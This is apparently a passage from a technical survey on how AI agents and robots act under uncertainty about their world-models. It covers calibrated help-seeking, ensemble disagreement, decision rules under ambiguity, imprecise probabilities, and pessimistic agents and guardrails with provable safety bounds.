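When a model is poor, calibration makes the robot ask for help more often rather than make more mistakes. Ren and colleagues saw this when they switched to an older language model, GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. The calibrated threshold still met the 85% target in that experiment, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

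KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action. In an office kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of cases but completed the task in 76%. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that new tasks resemble the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the second assumption is less plausible when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) still presents KnowNo as a way to limit risk when nobody can verify each action independently, such as when only the user knows what an instruction means.

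More recent work tries to reduce requests for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that a single option passes the threshold more often, then calibrates it in the usual way. It reports substantially fewer requests for help than other training methods, including in hardware tests on tasks and environments that differed from the training and calibration data. Those hardware results are encouraging, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover tasks and environments that differ in this way. Other researchers separate ambiguous instructions from difficult ones, which matters because a person can clear up an ambiguity in a few words but may not know how to solve a hard planning problem.

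### Widening the forecast

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used misfit instead of disagreement. Their small quadcopter shares a room with a walking person. Its model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal and gives each possible step u the probability

P(u) ∝ exp(β × Q(u))

where Q(u) is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal. Other researchers interpret β as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. With β at zero, every step is equally likely, and with a high β, the person almost always takes the most direct step. Lowering β flattens the forecast in the same way that tempering flattens a likelihood.

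The robot tracks a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after every step. This belief can change quickly. Suppose there are only two values, 10 and 0.05, and two possible steps, a direct one with Q = 0 and a sideways one with Q = −1. A sideways step has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the high value and 49% under the low one. If the robot starts 99% sure of the high value, a single sideways step cuts that to 0.9%, and it then takes 14 direct steps to return to 99%. Between updates, the robot also moves its belief slightly towards equal weights. This puts a floor under each value's probability, so that later steps can still change the belief.

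The method spreads its forecast over more of the room as confidence falls, instead of using an on-off flag. The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so the robot keeps a greater distance without having to stop.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying among them, with β either inferred or fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to the known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model, the version that inferred β kept further away from them and arrived sooner. When people turned towards an unknown goal, the version that inferred β was as safe as the other two and several seconds faster. Fixing β at 0.05 made the robot cautious all the time, which slowed it down without reliably making it safer.

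The 1% limit is weaker than it looks because, to save computation, the planner estimates the collision chance for the whole path from its riskiest single moment. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, even though its total collision chance would be about 8.6% if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

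Their method was too slow for crowds. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) write that earlier robots of this kind had to move slowly and dealt with at most two people. They represent the forecast with particles and process them in parallel on a graphics chip, which is 300 times faster than running equivalent methods on an ordinary processor. The robot updates its forecasts 125 times a second and can drive among several people with different goals.

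### When the models agree on a mistake

A disagreement flag works only if the models make different mistakes. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes of a steel bumper beam and tested them on five more. A band of two standard deviations around the average prediction should have contained the beam's true movement about 95% of the time. On one test crash it contained it only 5% of the time, because the networks agreed closely and shared an error. A single network that randomly switched off some of its units at each prediction gave wider bands, which contained the true movement throughout all five tests. Five crashes are a small sample, but they show that an ensemble can fail badly even on inputs close to its training data.

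*Wrong Together* (2026) measured shared error in models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. It found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the models. A flag based on disagreement cannot detect that shared part at any threshold.

Even a large spread among an ensemble's members may not reflect how much is unknown. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes a linear model with more weights than data points. The data determine some combinations of the weights, and all members agree on those. The other combinations keep the random starting values each member was given. Disagreement there depends on how widely the designer scattered those values, so doubling the scatter doubles the disagreement without changing what anyone knows about the world.

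Disagreement between models can shrink as the models get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compares the averages of groups of models. As the groups grow, the disagreement between their averages falls to zero. With 100 independently varying members per group, it is already a tenth of the disagreement between single members. A very large network may act as such a group internally, in which case an ensemble of large networks would agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

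Some evidence also supports using disagreement as a warning sign. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), prediction errors outside the recorded data are typically highly correlated with this kind of uncertainty, although misjudging it often makes the learned policy worse. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement among image classifiers predicted performance well on two unfamiliar datasets, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, even though the classifiers' confidence was badly calibrated on those datasets. But predicting average performance on a dataset is easier than deciding whether a particular action is safe.

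Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested disagreement in DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Disagreement ranked the model's errors well near the training data but less well further away, where a flag matters most. Adjusting the score for distance from the training data made the ranking worse in both transfer tests, while the unadjusted score remained informative in both.

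Errors that models share do less harm when the agent compares options. In *Wrong Together*, most of the shared error was the same in every country, so it largely cancels out when two countries are compared. Disagreement separated bad estimates from good ones better for differences between countries than for the estimates themselves. It scored 0.86 for the differences and about 0.70 for the estimates, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An agent may therefore do better to measure how much its models disagree about which of two actions is better, rather than about how good each one is. Using models with different designs or training data also helps, and a misfit check can catch an error that all of them share.

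### Ignored alarms and unsafe stops

Dangerous situations are usually rare, so even an accurate flag raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one situation in a thousand is dangerous, and a flag catches 95% of the dangerous ones but also goes up in 5% of the safe ones. Only about one alarm in 54 would be real. A person who answers all of them will soon start approving them without looking. This would undermine KnowNo's guarantee, which depends on correct answers. If a robot asks for help in 92% of trials and the person answers carelessly in a tenth of those, its success rate could fall by up to nine percentage points.

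The usual response is to make alarms less disruptive and involve people less often. An agent can handle a mild alarm by slowing down, and save questions for choices that only a person can settle. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots reduced their speed in uncertain situations. They also trained agents that received an ensemble's output as an input, so the agents could learn how to respond to conflicting advice instead of following a fixed rule. A learned response may suit more situations, but it is harder to inspect and could fail in situations unlike those in training.

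Stopping also isn't always safe. A car that halts in a motorway lane may cause the crash that the flag was meant to prevent, and a quadcopter cannot simply switch off its motors. Chow's rule allows for this because the penalty for abstaining depends on the situation. If the penalty is 50 points for stopping and 110 for an error, the agent should act whenever it is at least 55% sure. But if both options are bad, the agent has raised the flag too late. It should avoid positions from which it cannot stop safely. MOReL does something similar during practice by treating HALT as a disaster, which teaches the agent to avoid places where the flag would go up.

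### Freezing in a crowd

Caution can also stop a robot permanently. *L2B* (2020) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a place is so crowded that the planner rates every path unsafe, and the robot stops or takes unnecessary detours. Even small risks can add up to this. If each of 20 people has an independent 0.1% chance of stepping into the robot's way, the total risk is about 2%, and a robot with a limit of 1% will not move. Widening the forecasts, as Fisac and colleagues do, makes freezing more likely.

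Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued that better predictions are not enough to keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports their argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going, as long as its planner has no model of cooperation. In a dense crowd, people's current paths may leave no gap. Pedestrians get through because others make room for them, and a planner that treats people as moving obstacles can't take this into account. Trautman and Krause's method, which *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) summarizes, predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, assuming that they all cooperate to avoid collisions.

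That assumption suits people who are walking. To get past people standing still, researchers have tried robots that speak, gesture or gently touch someone to ask for space. The robot in *L2B* learns when to address pedestrians so that they clear a path. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead predict the areas where the robot would get stuck and steer around them early. They report that this reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios.

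Fisac and colleagues assume that the person will not react to the robot, because this is safe even if the person is looking at a phone. A robot that expects people to step aside will move more freely, but it may hit someone who doesn't, which is the danger the flag was meant to remove. It can reduce that risk by treating cooperation as one more model to check for misfit. It moves forward slowly, watches whether people make room, and stops relying on their cooperation if they don't.

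## Rules for choosing an action when models disagree

A flag can remove the riskiest actions, but the agent still has to choose among the rest, and its models may rank them differently. Suppose it has two models, A and B, and two actions with these average payoffs:

| Action | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +10 | −4 |
| Cautious | +3 | +2 |

If A is true, the bold action is better by 7 points. If B is true, the cautious one is better by 6.

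### One decision under several rules

To average across models, an agent multiplies each payoff by the probability of the model that predicts it, then adds the results. With equal weights, the bold action scores 3 and the cautious one 2.5, so the agent chooses the bold action. It switches to the cautious one when the probability of model A falls below 6/13, or about 46%.

A maximin agent scores each action by its lowest payoff under any model, then picks the action with the highest score. Here the bold action scores −4 and the cautious one scores 2, so the agent chooses caution. Because it considers only the worst case, it would still choose caution if the bold action paid a million points under model A. Its choice also depends on which models are in the set. If someone adds a third model, however improbable, under which the bold action pays 1 point and the cautious one loses 5, the agent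 chooses the bold action.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing the best and worst cases:

score = α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case

With α = 0 this is maximin, and with α = 1 the agent considers only the best case. For these payoffs, the agent acts boldly when α is above 46%. This matches the threshold for averaging only because both actions have their higher payoff under model A. In general, α is not the probability of any model, because it is the weight on each action's best case, and different actions can have their best cases under different models.

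A minimax-regret agent calculates each action's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best action under each model, and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Boldness has a regret of 6 points if B is true, and caution has a regret of 7 if A is true, so the agent acts boldly. If it can choose at random, it does better by acting boldly 54% of the time, which cuts its largest expected regret to 3.2 points. The drawback is that adding an option the agent would never take can change its choice. Suppose a third action loses 20 points under A and gains 10 under B. The largest regrets are then 14 for boldness, 8 for caution and 30 for the new action, so the agent switches to caution.

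Under maximality, the agent rejects an action only if some other action is better according to every model in the set. This allows both the bold and the cautious action, so the agent needs another way to choose between them. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule allows an action only if it is best under at least one set of weights on the models. An intermediate action that scores 4 points under model A and 0.5 under model B would pass the maximality test, since neither of the other actions is better under both models. Levi's rule excludes it because, whatever the weights, either the bold or the cautious action is better.

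| Rule | Bold | Cautious | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 3 | 2.5 | Bold |
| Maximin | −4 | 2 | Cautious |
| Hurwicz, α = 25% | −0.5 | 2.25 | Cautious |
| Hurwicz, α = 75% | 6.5 | 2.75 | Bold |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 6 | 7 | Bold |
| Maximality | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided |

### Between averaging and the worst case

The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, keeps the probabilities of the models but makes the agent dislike disagreement between them. An action's score is

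score = P(A) × φ(payoff under A) + P(B) × φ(payoff under B)

where φ is a curve that flattens as payoffs rise, so that a loss under one model outweighs an equal gain under another. A common choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a higher a means a stronger dislike. With equal weights and a = 0.1, the bold action is worth the same to the agent as a certain 0.73 points, and the cautious one the same as 2.49. With a = 0.01 the figures are 2.76 and 2.50, so the agent acts boldly. As a approaches zero the rule becomes averaging, and as a grows it approaches maximin.

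The curve applies to each model's average payoff, not to individual outcomes. A fair coin toss that wins 10 points or loses 4 involves only one model, so it is worth its full average of 3 points. The same two payoffs are worth only 0.73 points when they depend on which model is right. The agent can therefore prefer Ellsberg's known urn without being averse to ordinary gambles.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, a method from engineering. Their agent has a single reference model that it only partly trusts. It imagines an opponent who may replace that model with a worse one but must pay for the change:

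value = lowest possible (average payoff under the replacement + θ × its divergence from the reference)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in natural logarithms, and θ is the penalty per unit of divergence. Take an equal mix of A and B as the reference, with θ = 10. Against the bold action, the opponent raises the probability of B from 50% to 80%. This lowers the average payoff from 3 to −1.2 and incurs a penalty of 2.0, which is added to the payoff to give a value of about 0.73. Against the cautious action, the opponent has little to gain and raises the probability of B only to 52.5%. Both values match those from the smooth model with a = 0.1, because in this example the two formulas agree whenever a = 1/θ.

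Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, report that any agent that is averse to ambiguity and satisfies the other standard axioms acts as if nature chose the worst probabilities for it, subject to a penalty that depends on the probabilities chosen. Maximin is the extreme case in which the penalty is zero for every model inside the set and infinite for every model outside it.

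Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ by asking how easily data could distinguish the reference model from the replacement. For example, someone who must judge from 100 tosses whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time will be wrong about 16% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, the error rate is below 0.1%. An agent whose reference model is a fair coin should therefore take the 60% coin seriously after 100 tosses but not after 1,000.

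### What Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms give up

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which principles of choice lead to maximin. The main principle they weakened was independence, which requires an agent that prefers one bet to another to keep that preference when a coin toss gives both bets the same chance of being swapped for a third.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom because a third bet can act as a hedge. Suppose an agent values a bet on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn exactly as much as a bet on black. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, its chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. Independence implies that this mixture is worth no more than either bet alone, but an agent that dislikes ambiguity values it more. They therefore kept independence only for mixtures with a fixed payoff, which cannot hedge anything,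 and added an axiom that a mixture of two equally good bets is never worse than either one. An agent that satisfies these and the remaining standard axioms acts as if it had a set of probabilities and maximized its lowest expected payoff over that set.

The statistician Howard Raiffa had already used the coin to argue against ambiguity aversion. He reasoned that if tossing a coin makes the unknown urn as good as the known one, an agent with a coin has no reason to avoid the unknown urn. But once the coin has landed, the agent holds a bet on a single colour, and the chance of winning is ambiguous again.

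Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. Truman Bewley instead dropped it, so his agent prefers one option to another only when that option has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in its set. This rule leads to maximality and leaves the agent undecided between the bold and cautious actions.

### Varying the attitude of a sailing robot

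Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, tested how much pessimism lowers performance by varying α in a simulated sailing boat. The boat's broken rudder let it turn only 0, 45 or 90 degrees. It had to cross a 40-by-40 grid to reach a goal, earning more reward as it got closer and taking damage if it entered the reefs along the edges. The wind in each square had a 10% chance of shifting by 45 degrees.

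Since the wind could shift in any combination of squares, the planner almost never met the same situation twice and had too few samples to estimate probabilities precisely, so it left some probability unassigned. For example, if it gives one outcome 10% and another 30%, and leaves the remaining 60% unassigned, the first outcome's probability is anywhere from 10% to 70% and the second's from 30% to 90%. The planner used ranges like these to calculate each action's lowest and highest expected payoff, then combined the two with Hurwicz's formula.

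Beard and colleagues ran 500 trials with random starting points and goals. They compared their planner with UCT, a standard search method that does not account for rival models.

| Planner | Reefs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case only (α = 0) | Almost always avoided | Sometimes far lower than UCT |
| Moderate α | Somewhat more time in reefs | Up to about 10% higher than UCT |
| Best case only (α = 1) | Most time in reefs | Reduced by unnecessary gambles |

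UCT differs from their planner in other ways, such as how far ahead it looks, so the 10% gain may not all come from the agent's attitude. The comparison between values of α is more reliable because everything else stayed the same, and a moderate value did better than either extreme. The best value probably depends on the penalty for hitting a reef. The boat could sail on after damage, and a higher α would look worse if one mistake ended the voyage.

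Pessimism didn't guarantee safety either. Another planner, GBOP, also maximizes a lower bound on its payoff, yet it often got stuck in the reefs. Beard and colleagues suspect that its models contained too little information when so many outcomes were possible. If every action could end in disaster according to some model, comparing worst cases does little to help the agent choose.

### Can a rational belief be a set of probabilities?

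These rules leave open whether the set is only a convenient tool or could be what a perfectly rational agent believes. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) introduces the dispute with an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

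Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce defend such ranges of probabilities. They argue that the evidence is too unspecific to support a single number, so more computing power would not help. A range can also distinguish Ellsberg's urn with a known mix of colors from the one with an unknown mix, while a single figure would be 50% for both.

Sets can also represent indecision. If an agent is indifferent between the bold and cautious actions, adding 0.1 points to the cautious one makes the agent prefer it. An agent that is undecided under maximality stays undecided after the same change, because the bold action is still far better if A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this insensitivity to small improvements to answer the objection that indecision and indifference lead to the same behaviour.

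Averaging can also lose a property that all the models share. Suppose two events are independent under both of two models, but each event has a probability of 1/3 under one model and 2/3 under the other. The average gives each event a probability of 1/2 but gives both together 5/18 instead of 1/4, so the events are no longer independent. A defender of single probabilities can accept this, because seeing one event is evidence for the model that makes the other more probable.

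The unawareness argument takes the case against best guesses further. When an action has consequences far into the future, many of the possibilities that matter haven't occurred to anyone, and the known ones are too vague to have definite values. If every weight for model A from 30% to 70% is equally defensible, the bold action is better at some of these weights and worse at others. Picking 50% would hide that problem without solving it. For someone trying to do the most good for everyone, the argument implies that there is no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. This conclusion depends on the range being wide. If the evidence supported only weights from 50% to 70%, the bold action would be better at all of them. A July 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, rejects the argument for relying on sets of probabilities.

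Sets of probabilities are also hard to score. The logarithmic score rewards honest probabilities because it is strictly proper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have proved that no numerical score for sets can have this property, which makes it harder to train an agent to report an honest range.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no acceptable rule tells an agent how to act on a set of probabilities. He imagines offering an agent two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other:

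| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −10 | +15 |
| Bet 2 | +15 | −10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and won't change its mind about the rain, so refusing both is a mistake. An agent with a single probability of rain always accepts at least one bet, because it accepts bet 1 if that probability is below 60% and bet 2 if it is above 40%.

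If the agent's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. Many rules for sets of probabilities, including Levi's and Walley's, allow the agent to refuse both bets. It could avoid this by betting at the midpoint, 45%, but it would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. Elga objects that this brings back the false precision the set was meant to avoid.

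Elga also considers rules that link the two choices. The agent could narrow its range after refusing bet 1, but then it would change its opinion about the weather without any new evidence. It could plan to accept bet 2 if it refuses bet 1, but when the second offer comes, its possible gains and losses are the same as if nobody had offered it bet 1. He compares an unexplained rule against breaking plans to a rule against breaking mirrors.

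Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich found a gap in Elga's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they showed that one kind of rule for sets of probabilities does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. They also point out that the rule the other critics favour has odd consequences in other problems.

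A maximin agent can pass the test by working backwards and counting its total winnings. If it has accepted bet 1, its worst expected result is a loss of $5, and adding bet 2 turns this into a certain gain of $5. If it has refused bet 1, bet 2 alone has a worst expected result of −$7.50, so it would refuse bet 2 as well. Accepting bet 1 therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent accepts both bets. It doesn't need to commit to a plan, and after refusing bet 1 it treats bet 2 as if nobody had offered bet 1. An agent that uses maximality still has to compare whole plans, because accepting bet 2 remains optional after bet 1.

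### When evidence widens a belief

Working backwards is not enough if the agent learns something between choices. The philosopher Roger White described a case in which an agent becomes less certain whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect known as dilation.

An agent puts the probability of a statement X, such as an obscure historical claim, between 20% and 70%. Someone takes a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true statement on heads. They then paint over the coin so that only the writing shows. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 50%.

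If the coin lands with "X" facing up, it has landed heads only if X is true. The agent's probability of heads must therefore equal its probability of X, which is anywhere from 20% to 70%. If "not X" faces up, the range is 30% to 80%. The agent knew in advance that its range would be wide either way.

Now suppose the agent can win 10 points on heads or lose 8 on tails. Before looking, the bet is worth 1 point on average, so the agent accepts. The lowest expected payoff is −4.4 after seeing "X" and −2.6 after seeing "not X", so a maximin agent refuses in both cases. If it knows it will behave this way, it should give up as much as 1 point to avoid looking. By contrast, an agent with any single probability for X never loses on average by looking for free. If that probability is 70%, for example, it would accept only after seeing "X" and gain an extra 1.3 points on average.

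White thinks the widening is irrational, because the writing seems to reveal nothing about how the coin landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the writing is irrelevant only if the probability of X is exactly 50%. At any other value it is evidence about the coin, and each probability in the set updates correctly. The two final states also differ, even when the ranges for heads are the same, because the agent has seen different sides of the coin. This explains why the belief widens, but the information still leaves the agent worse off.

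Planning ahead removes it in this example. Before looking, the agent can decide to accept the bet whichever side appears. This plan is worth 1 point under every probability in the agent's set, but to follow it the agent must later accept a bet that maximin would then rule out. Elga's objection to unexplained plans applies here, although it is weaker for a machine whose designer can fix the policy in advance.

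Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such conflicts discredit ambiguity aversion in general. They use a version of Ellsberg's single urn, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. Suppose, with illustrative payoffs, that an agent can bet on black or red and wins 10 points if the ball drawn is that color. Before betting, it can give up 3 points for a side deal that earns 10 if the ball is yellow. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses its bet.

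Without the side deal, a maximin agent plans to bet on black, which guarantees it a one-in-three chance of winning. With the deal, it plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together guarantee a two-in-three chance. If it sticks to its plan after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, its choice between black and red depends on whether it bought a deal that has expired. If it ignores the expired deal, it switches to black. Since this switch cuts its guaranteed expected winnings from 6.7 points to 3.3, it would give up as many as 3.3 points to avoid being told.

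Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. In an experiment with no opponent, the same habit is a mistake. Their argument supports caution for an agent with adversaries, but it doesn't help an agent without them decide which of its models to use.

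### Sets too wide to learn

An agent that knows nothing about a question might start with the set of all probabilities from 0% to 100%. It will then never learn anything, which philosophers call belief inertia. Because the set includes probabilities arbitrarily close to 0%, some will remain tiny after any finite amount of evidence. Leaving out 0% and 100% doesn't help, because the remaining set has no lowest probability.

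Suppose the robot that doesn't know whether it is in the kitchen or the workshop sees a window every time it looks, and each report of a window is four times as likely in the kitchen as in the workshop. The table shows the lowest probability of the kitchen in the robot's set.

| Starting range | After 4 reports | After 10 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One in a million to 99.9999% | 0.03% | 51% |
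| 1% to 99% | 72% | 99.99% |

The remedy is therefore to restrict the set of probabilities, which amounts to putting a floor under each one before the evidence arrives. Walley accepts that an agent starting from complete ignorance can't learn, but notes that slightly narrower ranges can give reasonable results. Susanna Rinard argues that the full range is never a legitimate belief. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of sets.

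But someone has to justify where the restricted range begins. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is widespread if the set must include every probability compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains the dilemma this creates for people who want beliefs to reflect only evidence. They can keep the extreme probabilities and learn nothing, or remove them without any evidence for doing so.

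Another proposal is for the agent to drop any starting probability that made the observations much less likely than the best one did. If the cut-off is one hundredth of the best one's likelihood, a robot that starts with the full range will give the kitchen a probability above 99.98% after ten reports. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also restricts its set, keeping only the models with the highest posterior probabilities.

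Any restriction that lets an agent learn can also let it become falsely certain. Suppose the fair-coin agent's starting probabilities for "heads 40%" and "heads 60%" each range from 1% to 99%. After 1,000 tosses with 516 heads, its probability for "heads 60%" is at least 99.98%, even from a starting value of 1%. The range has narrowed to near-certainty in a false model, so a maximin agent will choose almost exactly as if that model were true.

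## What has been proved about agents that plan for the worst plausible model

Planning for the worst model in a set protects an agent only while the set contains a model that correctly predicts the danger. Most proofs about such agents therefore assume that one of the agent's models is true, then show that the agent is unlikely to discard it.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that weighs a countable collection of world-models. A model's predictions may depend on the whole history so far, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent:

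1. ranks its models by posterior weight;
2. keeps models from the top of the list until their combined weight exceeds β;
3. finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models;
4. either follows that policy or lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe.

Suppose a robot has four models and a choice of two routes, with these expected rewards:

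| Model | Weight | Running total | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 25% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 15% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| D | 5% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

With β at 75%, the robot keeps A and B and takes the fast route, whose worst case is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the slow route. With β at 90%, it also keeps C and takes the slow route, whose worst case is now 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the fast route. With β at 95%, it must also keep D, because the total must exceed β, and the fast route's worst case drops to zero. Averaging over all four models would favour the fast route, with about 0.75 compared with 0.59 for the slow route.

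To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights. It calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. With β at 90%, the robot's worst-case value is 0.55. If the mentor would get 0.85 under the drawn models, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot defers with a probability of 15%. The agent also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

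Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the value of the agent's policy approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The proofs assume that the agent's collections include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. For any value of β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

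### Respecting precedent

The main safety result is that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes a given event unless the mentor's action has already caused it.

The proof gives the true model a gloomy twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can separate the two, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c. If the twin's weight is greater than 1 − β, the agent must keep it, because the other models cannot add up to more than β without it. Any policy whose next action causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else if any policy has a positive worst case, and otherwise it will ask the mentor. If w is the prior weight of the true model, the guarantee is

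P(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

The collection must therefore contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem covers events that a program can check for within somewhat tighter limits. Nobody has to define the event or even be able to recognize it when it occurs.

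But someone has to choose β, and a safe value depends on c and w, which nobody knows. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 1% and its twin with a tenth of that. To keep the chance of failure at or below 5%, β must be at least 99.995%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, so the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. That wouldn't change c, so the twin's weight could reach at most 9%, and β would still have to be about 99.5%.

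### Why the true model keeps its weight

The guarantee needs the true model's weight to stay high enough, which follows from Bayes' rule. Let w_t be that weight after t observations. Let P(x) be the probability that the true model gives to the next observation x, and M(x) the agent's own forecast, averaged over all its models. Then

1/w_{t+1} = (1/w_t) × M(x)/P(x)

Since x occurs with probability P(x), the average of M(x)/P(x) is the sum of M(x) over the observations with P(x) > 0. That sum is at most 1, so the reciprocal of the weight never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

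Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain this with a share price that never rises on average. If the chance were higher than 1 in k, an investor could buy the share, wait for it to reach k times its price and make money on average. Setting k to 1/δ gives

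P(w_t ever falls below δ × w_0) ≤ δ

A true model that starts with a weight of 1% therefore has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%. This holds whatever the agent does, even without an added floor. The weight need not rise, however, since an agent that never tries an option may learn nothing about it.

The coin agent starts with equal weights on two models, "heads 40%" and "heads 60%". If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the inequality implies that the true model's weight has at most a 2% chance of ever falling below 1%; the exact figure is 0.8%. If the coin is fair, the inequality gives no such bound for either model, because the reciprocal of each weight now rises on average. It starts at 2, and one toss changes it to 1.67 or 2.5, which average 2.08.

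Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that each false model's weight keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Over a long run of fair tosses, a pessimistic agent with β at 99% would usually plan with a single false model.

In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the twin stays in the set as long as the true model's weight is above (1 − β)/c. This threshold is δ times the prior w, where δ = (1 − β)/(c × w) is the theorem's limit on the chance of failure. In their proof, Cohen and Hutter call the reciprocal of the true model's weight a martingale, meaning that its average stays level. Strictly, this is true only if every observation the models allow is possible in reality. If a coin always lands heads and the only rival model is "heads 50%", the reciprocal falls from 2 to 1.5 after one toss. The theorem still holds because the inequality needs only a supermartingale, whose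 average never rises, and this is the term Bengio and colleagues use.

### Vetting another agent's actions

Bengio and colleagues apply the inequality to a guardrail, a program that vetoes dangerous actions proposed by another system. The guardrail ranks its theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and those ranked above it. Its risk estimate for an action is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the estimate never understates the true risk of any action.

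Suppose models A to D put the risk of an action at 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, and their weighted average is 3.8%. With α at 10%, the guardrail keeps A, B and C and reports 5%. With α at 4%, it keeps all four and reports 40%. If the models started with equal weights, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 1.25%.

The paper also covers independent observations from a fixed source. In that case, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is needed.

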